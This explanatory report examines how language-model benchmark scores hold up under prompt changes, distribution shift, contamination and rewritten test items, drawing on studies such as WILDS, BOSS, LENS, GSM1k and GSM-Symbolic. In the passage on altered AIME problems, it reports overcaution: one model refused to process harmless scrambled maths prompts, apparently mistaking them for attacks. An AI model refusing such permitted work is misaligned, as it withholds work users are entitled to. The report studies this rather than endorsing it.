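Until recently, researchers had mostly tested such methods separately. *When Punctuation Matters* (2025) presents the first systematic comparison of five methods, including both fine-tuning and prompt-based ones, under the same conditions. It covers 52 tasks and eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and it also examines how sensitive GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 still are to changes of format. It tests the methods under several kinds of distribution shift, which matters because a model may simply learn the formats it was trained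 on. Sadrieh ran into this problem when the gains from methods that penalise differences in probabilities or representations didn't carry over to new data.

Sadrieh's own proposal is based on how different wordings conflict within a training step. The training software calculates a gradient for each wording, then normally averages the gradients to decide how to adjust every parameter of the model. But for 57% of the parameters, the gradients for at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the total adjustment.

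One of the two new methods, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest adjustments, finds the direction most of the rest share, and averages only the adjustments in that direction. If the adjustments for three wordings are +3, +2 and −1, and all are large enough to keep, Prompt-TIES gives +2.5, while the ordinary average is about +1.3. The other method, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

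Sadrieh compared both new methods with earlier training methods on four models, from two families and in two sizes. When all of a model's parameters were trainable, the new methods nearly halved the variance per item with little loss of accuracy. Training on many wordings gave the highest accuracy, but it didn't reliably make individual answers steadier. These results come from one thesis, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for the largest models. Only people who can retrain a model can use these methods. Customers of a closed model can instead change their prompts, turn on reasoning or pay for several answers.

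## What counts as distribution shift for a language model, and how is it measured?

A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves a question and its correct answer unchanged. Once a model is in use, people also ask it different questions, and sometimes the correct answers change. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model scored 84% on a sample of last year's messages. That score could become outdated in several ways, even if the model stays the same.

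### Inputs, mix and answers

If a shop adds voice dictation, a customer who would have typed "Could you tell me where my parcel is?" may instead say "um hi yeah where's my parcel it was meant to come Tuesday", but the correct reply is the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) calls this covariate shift. P(*x*), which describes how often each input *x* occurs, changes, but P(*y* | *x*), which describes how likely each answer *y* is to be the correct one for that input, does not.

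The mix of topics may also change. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, describe data as a mixture of domains, such as topics, hospitals or groups of users:

P(*x*, *y*) = Σ *q_d* · P*_d*(*x*, *y*)

where *q_d* is the share of domain *d* and P*_d* describes the data within it. Suppose the shop's model answers 90% of delivery questions correctly and 60% of questions about faulty goods. If 80% of messages concern deliveries, its score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. If a product recall cuts that share to 30%, the score falls to 69%, although the model does as well as before on each topic. Koh and colleagues call a change in the proportions of familiar domains subpopulation shift. They usually judge a model by its worst domain (here 60%), which doesn't depend on the mix. When the test domains are entirely new, they speak of domain generalisation.

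Finally, the correct answer to the same message may change. The answer to "Can I return these shoes after three weeks?" is yes while the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but becomes no if the shop shortens the period to 14. This is concept shift, a change in P(*y* | *x*). The messages may look the same as before, so software that monitors only the messages would not detect the shift.

### Training on one source and testing on another

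Researchers who train a model themselves can create a shift on purpose. They train it on one source, then compare its score on held-out data from that source with its score on data from another.

WILDS applies this design to ten datasets, three of which consist of text or code: toxic comments that mention different demographic groups, product reviews by different users, and code from different repositories. Koh and colleagues selected shifts that substantially lowered performance. Their appendix describes others that didn't, including changes of product category and time in Amazon reviews. WILDS therefore shows that some realistic shifts lower performance, but not how often shifts in general do.

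Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also selected for large drops in performance when they built BOSS, a later suite for language tasks, in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*. The suite covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones. The training dataset had to be large and varied, and the test datasets had to come from different sources and differ in meaning. Yuan, Chen and colleagues preferred test datasets on which a trained model did worst.

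For sentiment analysis (classifying text as positive, negative or neutral), Yuan and colleagues trained a model called T5-large on Amazon reviews and tested it on other datasets. They also measured how similar each dataset was to the Amazon reviews, by comparing the average numerical representations of their texts. These are most of the candidates:

| Test data | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy |
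|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 90.9% |
| DynaSent (sentences meant to be hard for models) | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Yelp reviews | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| IMDb film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| SST (single sentences from film reviews) | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 24.7 | 49.9% |

BOSS uses DynaSent, SST and SemEval. DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews than the other four datasets are, but it produced the lowest score, so similarity was a poor guide to accuracy. People wrote some of DynaSent's sentences to fool a model, so its score reflects difficulty as well as shift. IMDb is easier because it has no neutral reviews, which raises its score.

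Yuan and colleagues then compared fine-tuned models, which were trained further on each task's training dataset, with large models that were only given a prompt. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted without solved examples. "Home" means the source of the fine-tuned model's training data, and "shifted" is the average over the three other datasets. The last two tasks are scored with F1, which gives partial credit.

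| Task | Fine-tuned, home | Fine-tuned, shifted | GPT-3.5 Turbo, home | GPT-3.5 Turbo, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 76.1 | 68.7 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.8 | 48.9 |
| Finding names | 79.9 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 93.1 | 50.8 | 81.2 | 54.2 |

The fine-tuned models scored higher than the large models on all five home datasets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the large models did better on most of the shifted datasets, but the margin was narrow. GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-davinci-003, a related OpenAI model, beat the fine-tuned models on seven to nine of those 15 datasets, depending on the model and on whether the prompt contained solved examples. Neither beat them on any of the three shifted datasets for finding names. The models date from 2023 or earlier,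 so the scores are of historical interest, but the comparison has a flaw that also affects tests of newer models.

### Outside which data?

GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentiment score fell by 12 points from Amazon reviews to the shifted datasets, while the fine-tuned model's fell by 33. The smaller drop is not evidence of greater robustness, because Amazon reviews were in-distribution only for the fine-tuned model. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on more Amazon reviews than tweets, so for that model the four datasets can only be treated as tests of unequal difficulty.

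Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which datasets are out of distribution for large models, and that the only confirmed shift is over time, to data published after a model's training data ends. Newly written test items, the subject of the next section, rely on the same idea. HELM left out distribution shift partly because models' training data was undisclosed.

Other papers have used the label more freely. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its test datasets are out of distribution for the models. A 2025 survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, still presents BOSS as a notable suite for testing generalisation to data unlike the training data. *aiXamine* (2025), a safety-testing platform, includes film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, for example with "doth" instead of "do".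 Training data drawn from much of the web very probably includes Shakespeare, so "doth" is odd in a film review but not new to the model. Such a test measures how well a model handles a change of style, which is closer to a perturbation than to unfamiliar data.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring shift from a known dataset. The shop can compare this year's messages with the ones in its test without knowing what data the developer used to train the model. That comparison shows whether the old score still applies, but not whether the model fails because the new messages are unfamiliar or because they are hard.

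### Effective robustness

Even when the training data is known, the size of the drop in accuracy can be misleading. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses nearly three times as many percentage points but is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data.

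To separate robustness from general ability, Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers. Among models with no special training for robustness, accuracy on the ordinary test predicted accuracy on shifted images well, and on one test almost perfectly. Effective robustness is how far a model lies above or below this trend:

*ρ* = shifted accuracy − *β*(ordinary accuracy)

where *β* is the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts. Taori and colleagues fitted the trend as a straight line after converting accuracies to log-odds:

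log(*β*/(1 − *β*)) = *w* · log(*x*/(1 − *x*)) + *b*

Here *x* is the ordinary accuracy, and *w* and *b* come from the fit. If *w* is 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by the same number. Suppose that number is 7/12. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 7/12 gives odds of 7 to 3, so the trend predicts 70%. If the model scores 74%, its effective robustness is +4 points.

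A model that scores 90% on the ordinary test and 80% on the shifted one has an effective robustness of −4 points, because the trend predicts 84%. A buyer should still prefer it for the shifted data, because 80% is better than 74%. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method protects against shift or just produces a better model. However, a method can raise effective robustness while making a model worse. On one test with video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks were 6.7 points above the trend on average, but they scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than comparable models without this training.

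Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial image changes, such as noise or blur, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. If the same is true of text, a model that handles typos well may still do badly on questions from a new source.

Measuring effective robustness requires a stable trend between home and shifted scores, and language tasks don't always have one. Yuan and colleagues compared the two scores across fine-tuned models that varied in size and training. As home scores improved, shifted scores rose linearly for sentiment analysis and name recognition. For finding answers in a passage, they rose slowly at first and then quickly. For deciding whether one text follows from another, they mostly fell before they rose. On a set of toxic comments altered to mislead models, they fell steadily.

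Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts, such as counting the words two sentences share, and only later the task itself. A straight line fitted to results from such models would make some look robust only because of their stage of training.

### When no test set matches the training data

Measuring effective robustness also requires a test that is ordinary for every model in the comparison. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared image models trained on ImageNet, a labelled photo collection, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. With the same models and the same shifted images, the YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet served as the ordinary test, and the ImageNet models seemed more robust when YFCC did.

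The contradiction arises because a model does worse on an ordinary test that doesn't match its training data, so the trend predicts a lower score on shifted data. In the example above, a model that scores 80% on a matching test and 70% on shifted data lies on the trend. If the evaluator uses a mismatched test instead and the model scores 75%, its odds are 3 to 1 and the trend predicts about 64% on shifted data. The model still scores 70% there, so it appears to have six points of effective robustness.

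Shi and colleagues solved this by predicting shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests, one for each training source. On average, models trained on LAION, another web collection, fell from 5.96 points above the trend to 0.00. Downloaded LAION models not used to fit the trend fell from 22.59 points above it to 1.30, although they were still 7.5 points above it on one of the four shifted tests. An earlier paper, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), had ruled out the amount of training data as the cause of such gains. The later result suggests that much of the apparent gain came from the choice of ordinary test.

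This solution requires knowing each model's training data, so it isn't available for most commercial language models. These models also may not share a trend. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no obvious linear trend among image models trained on many different datasets, and language models from different developers are also trained on different datasets. Anyone who reports effective robustness for them should calculate it with several ordinary benchmarks. If a model is above the trend with one benchmark and below it with another, its effective robustness doesn't support a conclusion.

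### LENS: shift in real prompts

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, deal with undisclosed training data by doing their own fine-tuning. This doesn't reveal a model's earlier training data, but two copies of the same model were trained on the same earlier data, so a difference between them must come from the fine-tuning.

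Their framework, LENS, uses WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access in return for letting researchers use their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and reply from about 479,000 conversations classified as English, and divided them in three ways:

| Division | Groups | Training and test pairs |
|---|---|---|
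| Time | 12 consecutive periods of equal size, called "months" | 64 |
| User group | 8 groups, by when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day | 56 |
| Place | 9 cities, states or regions | 72 |

For each of the 192 pairs, two copies of a model answered the same 100 test prompts. The mismatched copy was trained on prompts from an earlier period, another user group or another place. The matched copy, which the paper calls the oracle, was trained on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. GPT-4o then judged which reply was better. The base models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, and each copy was trained on 5,000 or 10,000 prompts with their replies.

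#### Measuring shift without labels

LENS estimates shift from the prompts alone, so nobody has to write correct answers. It compares 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts using four measures.

MAUVE uses the model's internal activations to group similar prompts, then compares how common each group is in the two samples. A value of 1 means the samples match, and a value near 0 means they hardly overlap. The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift and lower values mean more shift. BLEU measures how many word sequences the samples share. Perplexity measures how poorly the fine-tuned model predicts the test prompts.

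The table gives averages over the three base models. The last three columns show how often the mismatched copy lost, won or tied against the matched one.

| Division | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

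All three measures in the table showed more shift between the groups than between random samples. Perplexity was less useful, and by that measure the user groups were slightly closer together than random samples.

#### How far did performance fall?

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched copy lost, not a fall in accuracy or quality. A reply can lose because it is useless or only slightly less complete than the other one.

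The three divisions also gave very different results. Without any shift, the two copies should win equally often. Of the comparisons that produced a winner, the matched copy won about 54% on the time division and at least 98% on the user group and place divisions.

Measured shift doesn't explain this difference. According to MAUVE, the user groups differed less than the time periods did, but the mismatched copy lost about twice as often across user groups. When models trained on prompts from Tokyo answered prompts from California, MAUVE was 0.54 and the loss rate was 77%. The split by time period had the same average MAUVE but a loss rate of 44%. A company could therefore use such a measure as a warning that its users have changed, but not to estimate how much worse the replies have become.

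Part of the difference probably comes from how the training sets were chosen. In the time division, the matched copy trained on prompts from every period up to the test period, including the earlier periods that the mismatched copy trained on, so the two training sets could be very similar. In the other divisions, the two sets came from entirely separate groups.

The matched copy may also have had an advantage that had little to do with the group's general habits. Its training prompts could come from the same people as the test prompts, and Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent the same template with small changes. The copy may therefore have been trained on requests almost identical to those in the test. Training it on prompts from other people in the same group would show whether it still wins 98% of the time.

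The larger Qwen model lost to its matched copy about as often as the smaller model lost to its own. Extra size may still help, because the larger model also faced a larger opponent. The results apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes a small model on prompts from a narrow group of users. They are weaker evidence about a general assistant trained on prompts from many groups.

### Time, domain and language

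The time division gives the clearest evidence of gradual change, because both the measured shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between training and test periods. For example, a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and won 30%. Seegmiller and Preum also read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show the differences between groups. The later prompts tended to be longer and to give more instructions about format, which suggests people had learned what to ask for. A benchmark made of short, casual requests from 2023 would not reflect that change.

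Passages, as well as prompts, change over time. Seegmiller and Preum cite a 2025 experiment by Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro in which reading comprehension fell by up to 70% on passages that had evolved naturally from the versions in the models' training data. That figure is the largest fall and doesn't indicate what is typical. For changes of domain, they cite an older finding by Yang and colleagues that language models' performance frequently fell by 20% on shifted versions of standard language tasks.

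LENS provides only indirect evidence about language. Seegmiller and Preum kept conversations that a classifier labelled as English, but one of the Paris prompts they print is in French. Some of the shift between places may therefore come from differences in language, and some from regional varieties of English.

Scores in different languages are difficult to compare because the tests may not be equally hard. In Super-NaturalInstructions, copying an answer from the prompt earned far more credit on tasks in other languages than on English ones, so a model could score higher in those languages without understanding them better than English. Using professionally translated items and the same scoring rule would make the comparison fairer, but it would leave out questions that only speakers of one language tend to ask.

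### Measuring shift in deployment

None of these designs measures how a finished product performs for its own users. WILDS and BOSS can show that training on a single source risks a large drop in performance on other sources, but their shifts were chosen because they reduce performance. LENS uses real prompts, but they come from people who chose a free research service, and the models it tests are not the ones those people were using.

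To measure the effect directly, the shop would need a random sample of current messages, each labeled with its correct answer and topic. It should also rerun the old test on the same day as the new one. If the old test's score is still 84%, neither the model nor the test software has changed in a way that affects the old items, and any difference on the new messages comes from the messages or their labeled answers.

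The shop can then work out how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the change in topics. Suppose the model scores 64% on the new messages, 30% of which are about deliveries. If its accuracy on each topic had stayed the same, it would have scored 69% on this mix, so the change in topics accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost. The other five come from something else, such as new wording, harder questions or a change in the shop's rules.

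Staff can look for changed rules by checking the old answer key against current policy. They can answer a sample of old and new messages themselves to find out whether the new ones are harder. Taori and colleagues relied on a similar check, citing an experiment in which people were about as accurate on a new set of images as on the original ones. If staff do equally well on both sets of messages and the rules haven't changed, the model probably has trouble with the new wording or content.

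With 400 labelled messages, a score of 64% has a 95% interval of about 4.7 points either way, so chance could account for nearly all of the five-point remainder. With 1,600 messages, the interval shrinks to about 2.4 points either way. The old accuracy on each topic is also an estimate, so the old test needs enough messages about faulty goods, which made up only a fifth of last year's messages.

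## Do scores hold on fresh and rewritten test questions?

A benchmark score can overstate how well a model answers new questions of the same kind if its training data contained test items or close copies of them. This problem is called contamination. Developers train models on text from much of the web, where most benchmarks are freely available. They commonly delete training text that shares long word sequences with a benchmark, but this leaves paraphrases in place.

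How much contamination raises a score depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of the items and solves a share *a* of the rest. Its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*, and on fresh items of equal difficulty it would fall by

*c*(1 − *a*)

If *c* is 20% and *a* is 70%, the model scores 76% and its score falls by six points. If *a* is 95%, the score falls by only one point with the same amount of memorisation. A small fall is therefore weak evidence that a strong model's training data was clean.

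### Three kinds of new question

Researchers have mostly studied this with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In one, Natalia sells hair clips to her friends. The table shows three ways to test whether a model that solves this problem has learned the skill or memorized the problem.

| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original item | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many altogether? | 72 |
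| New item, same specification | Lee buys six shares at $40 each. At what price per share would selling them earn $24? | $44 |
| Variant from a template | Natalia sells 30 clips in April and a fifth as many in May. How many altogether? | 36 |
| Edit that changes the task | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many more in April? | 24 |

A model that has memorised only the number 72 fails all three tests. One that has memorised the steps (divide, then add) passes the template variant but fails the edit, which needs a subtraction, and the new item, which needs entirely different steps.

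None of the tests rules out a narrow skill, because a model trained on thousands of similar problems could pass them all and still do badly under distribution shift, when given another kind of mathematics. Any of the new questions may also be harder than the original, so a model can fail it without having memorised anything.

### GSM1k: new items to an old specification

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe GSM1k, a set of new problems that they commissioned at Scale AI, a data company, and initially kept private. Writers looked at three GSM8K problems and, without using language models, wrote a new one with the same number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed all the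 checks. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team removed more problems until the sizes matched, leaving 1,205.

The team then tested whether the two sets were equally hard. People who saw one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K picked it out 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems. With so few people, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.8 problems, so this check rules out a large difference in difficulty but not a modest one.

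The largest falls in score from GSM8K to GSM1k were 8 points. Nearly all sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The leading models of 2024, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no fall. For a model that scores about 70% on both sets, chance can produce a gap of up to 3.6 points either way (95% interval). A two-point fall in one model could therefore easily be random, but an eight-point fall or a fall throughout a family is hard to attribute to chance.

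To find out whether contamination was the cause, Zhang, Da and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test items. Scores tended to fall further for models that assigned it a higher probability, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Llemma and Math-Shepherd were clear exceptions. Llemma's score hardly fell, although its developers had found a few GSM8K items in its training data, while Math-Shepherd assigned the test text a fairly low probability and its score still fell a lot. The team suggest that developers can also fit a model to a benchmark indirectly, by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version scores best.

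Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall. The researchers doubt that the company removed test questions from the training data for just one model, and infer that strong models learn the general skill even if they have seen the test. The formula above is consistent with this, since a model that can solve nearly every problem gains little from memorizing answers. Weaker models had also learned some of the skill. Phi-2's score fell 6 points, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

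### GSM-Symbolic: fifty variants of each item

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates instead of writing new ones. They replaced the names and numbers with variables, gave each variable a permitted range, and added conditions such as divisibility to keep the answers whole. They then generated 50 variants of each problem, making 50 test sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models on these sets, with eight solved examples in the prompt and the most probable token chosen at each step.

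For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the 50 new scores. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Scores barely fell for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, but fell clearly for several smaller models. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

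They also reported large differences between the 50 sets, with the best and worst more than 12 points apart for Gemma2 9B and about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce gaps this large. If a model had an 80% chance of solving every variant, scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of 50 sets would beat the worst by about 18. The smaller gaps observed are what one would expect from a model that is reliable on most templates and erratic on some.

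Another test, GSM-NoOp, added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In an invented example, the problem about Natalia might add that six of the clips she sold in May were smaller than the rest. The answer is still 72, but a model that subtracts the small clips gets 66. Accuracy fell by as much as 65%, and putting solved versions of the same question in the prompt didn't fix this. That drop is too large to be due to chance. But school problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, so some people would probably make the same mistake, and their error rate would be the right comparison.

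### Noise and larger numbers

The falls on the main GSM-Symbolic set were much smaller, and Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, argue that they don't support so broad a conclusion. They ran 20 of the open models again and fitted this model to each one's answers:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* · *V* + *uᵢ*

Here *P* is the chance of a correct answer, *V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and *uᵢ* allows each template *i* to have its own difficulty. The team tested whether *b* differs from zero. Fifty variants of one problem are not independent, so the team estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole templates. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

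The other 12 may still have got worse. There are only 100 original problems, and a score of 80% on 100 problems has a 95% interval of about eight points either way. Comparing variants with their own originals narrows the interval, but a fall of a few points could still go undetected. Overall, 21 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants. If the models were independent and equally likely to score higher or lower, the probability of that would be below one in 2,000. But they all answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easy, nearly every model's score would have fallen.

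There is some evidence that the original questions were easier than the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to keep the new numbers close to the old ones, but Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers. They measured the load of a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numerals, so 48 adds about 1.7 and 480 adds about 2.7. When they included this load in their statistical model, the effect of the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight language models.

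For five of the eight, the effect also stopped being significant under each of four other prompt formats. In two of these formats, the model wrote a Python function, so the computer did the arithmetic. The re-evaluation left out GSM-NoOp, and its objections don't apply to that result.

### Numeric remapping

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, avoid large numbers and build the templates automatically. A language model turns each problem into a formula, such as 48 + 48/2 for Natalia's clips, and software checks that the formula gives the known answer. The model then proposes new values, the software recalculates the answer (30 + 30/5 = 36), and the model lists the phrases that have to change. The software changes only those phrases.

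The team started from problems that GPT-OSS 120B had solved and tested three models on new versions of them. MAWPS and MultiArith are other sets of arithmetic problems, mostly shorter and more regular than those in GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, remapped | MAWPS, remapped | MultiArith, remapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.2% |
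| Gemma4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.2% | 98.4% |

Barker and colleagues report that scores on GSM8K fell by 12, 19 and 26 points. They assume a starting score of 100% because the source problems had already been solved, but only GPT-OSS had solved them all. GPT-OSS got 1,885 of the 2,000 original problems right and Gemma4 got 1,627, so Gemma4 can have solved at most 86% of the source problems. If the problems that passed the later checks were typical, Gemma4's score fell by at most 12 points and DeepSeek-R1's by at most seven.

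Selection also inflates GPT-OSS's 12-point fall, because a model that solved a problem once might not solve it again, even with the same numbers. On the same assumption, this could account for at most six of the 12 points, so some of the fall is probably real.

Faulty rewrites may explain part of the remaining difference. If a number appears twice in a problem and only one mention is changed, the question no longer matches its answer. The checks removed 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 6% for MAWPS and 4% for MultiArith. GSM8K's long, varied problems give both the models and the rewriting software more chances to make mistakes, so errors by either could explain the contrast between the datasets. The team also says that some models' long replies may have been cut off or misread. Running all three models several times on the original versions of the same 732 problems would settle most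 of these doubts.

### Altered competition problems

School arithmetic is easy for current reasoning models, so newer tests alter competition problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model fails after a problem's numbers are changed, it is unclear whether its reasoning or its arithmetic went wrong, so they keep the mathematics of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and alter the text in 13 ways. Some reverse the letters of each word, some mix in a second problem, and one writes the text back and forth through a grid. When the text needs decoding, the prompt explains how to decode it.

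GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while open-weight models lost up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to process the scrambled prompts, so its result is weak evidence of its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that safety training leads the model to treat such text as an attempted attack.

The scrambling doesn't change the difficulty of the mathematics, but models must decode each problem before solving it. Replies that reached a limit of 32,000 tokens counted as failures, which penalises models that need many tokens to decode. To separate the effect of decoding from that of long earlier work, the team also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and scored only the last. All the open-weight models did worse on that last problem than when they got it alone, so long earlier work can lower accuracy even without decoding.

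Good results here don't rule out contamination. The numbers and answers stay the same, so a model that decodes enough of a well-known problem to recognise it can give the answer from memory. Changing the numbers would catch this, but arithmetic errors could then also lower the score, which is the confusion Golikov and colleagues want to avoid.

Scores can also fall because the rewritten questions are harder. *RIDE* (2025) deliberately rewrites competition problems to make them harder, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking both lost accuracy on the rewrites, as one would expect on harder problems, with or without memorised answers.

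The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) has experts alter olympiad problems without changing the answer, for example by relying on mathematical conventions or unstated assumptions. On one problem, GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 70% to 20% after the change. A skilled person can therefore find an edit that sharply lowers a model's score, but one problem isn't enough to tell how often ordinary rewording would do the same. Leaving a premise unstated may also make the problem harder for people.

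### When the same answer is the error

A model can look robust because it is not sensitive enough to the question, which is why HELM added contrast sets. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models for this fault on 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. They gradually deleted words, replaced common words with obscure technical terms, or swapped a decisive word such as "max" for "min". They ran each model's program on the tests for the original problem. A program that still passes after a swap has probably solved the wrong task.

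In an invented example, the original problem asks for the largest sum of three neighbouring numbers in a list, and the edited one asks for the smallest. For the list 4, 1, 7, 2, 9, 3, the sums are 12, 10, 18 and 14, so the edit changes the correct answer from 18 to 10.

| Program the model writes after the edit | Output | Original test | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old program, unchanged | 18 | passes | no |
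| A correct new program | 10 | fails | yes |
| A new program that wrongly counts 0 as a possible sum | 0 | fails | no |

A model that writes the first program gives the same answer to both versions, so it would get full marks for output consistency even though its answer should have changed.

When the original function names were kept, 46% of programs still passed the old tests after word swaps. Ismailov and Asanova conclude that the models adapted in the other 54% of cases. That figure is too high, because it counts both the second and third programs in the table as adapted. About 8% to 15% of programs failed even on the unedited problems.

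Function names had a strong influence. A function called something like `maxSum` contradicts an instruction to find the smallest sum, and a reader might reasonably wonder which of the two is the mistake. When the researchers replaced the names with a neutral word, the share that passed the old tests after a swap fell to 34%. The names also explain how models could pass 85% of the time while words were disappearing from the prompt. (The paper describes this as losing 90% of the prompt, but deleting a tenth of the remaining words ten times leaves about 35%.)

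The changes to technical terms are weaker evidence. In one problem, a program has to count the segments of a text, meaning unbroken runs of non-space characters. The edit changed "characters" to "phonemes", the sounds of a language, and all the models kept their old solution. Ismailov and Asanova treat that as a failure, but spaces still separate the segments, so the old solution arguably still gives the right count.

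Reasoning didn't help, since reasoning models kept the old solution 4 percentage points more often than ordinary models after edits involving technical terms, and about as often after word swaps. A better evaluation would run each program on new tests written for the edited problem and credit a model only if it solves both the original and edited versions.

### How to control for difficulty

When a model scores lower on the rewritten test than on the original, its old score doesn't carry over to the new items. This tells buyers what they need to know if their questions resemble the new ones. The drop alone doesn't justify accusing the developer of contamination or denying that the model can reason, because harder items also lower scores.

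One control, as with paraphrases, is to have people answer both versions. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 80%, and the people fall from 85% to 78%. In log-odds, the people's fall is 0.47. Subtracting 0.47 from the model's original log-odds of 2.20 gives 1.73, or 85%. Difficulty then accounts for about five points of the model's ten-point fall, and the other five need a different explanation. This control is imperfect because people and models don't find the same things hard. Larger numbers, for example, may make a question harder for a model working without tools but hardly affect a person with a calculator.

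The designers of a new benchmark can write twice as many items as they need, publish a random half, and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, the halves differ in difficulty only by chance, for both people and models. If a model trained after publication scores higher on the public half, exposure to those items is the likely cause. With 1,200 items in each half and a model that scores about 80%, a gap of more than about three points would be hard to explain by chance.

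## Do safety and medical tests depend on the prompt as well?

Unlike mathematics problems, many safety and medical tests have no answer key. People disagree about whether a reply is harmful, and doctors disagree about whether a patient needs an appointment. The score therefore depends on who judges the reply as well as on how the evaluator words the request.

Safety and medical tests also inform decisions that depend on a threshold. For example, a developer may release a model only if its rate of harmful replies stays below some limit, so a change in prompt wording can matter even when it doesn't change how models rank. The failures that matter most may also be too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size.

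### The judge's instructions

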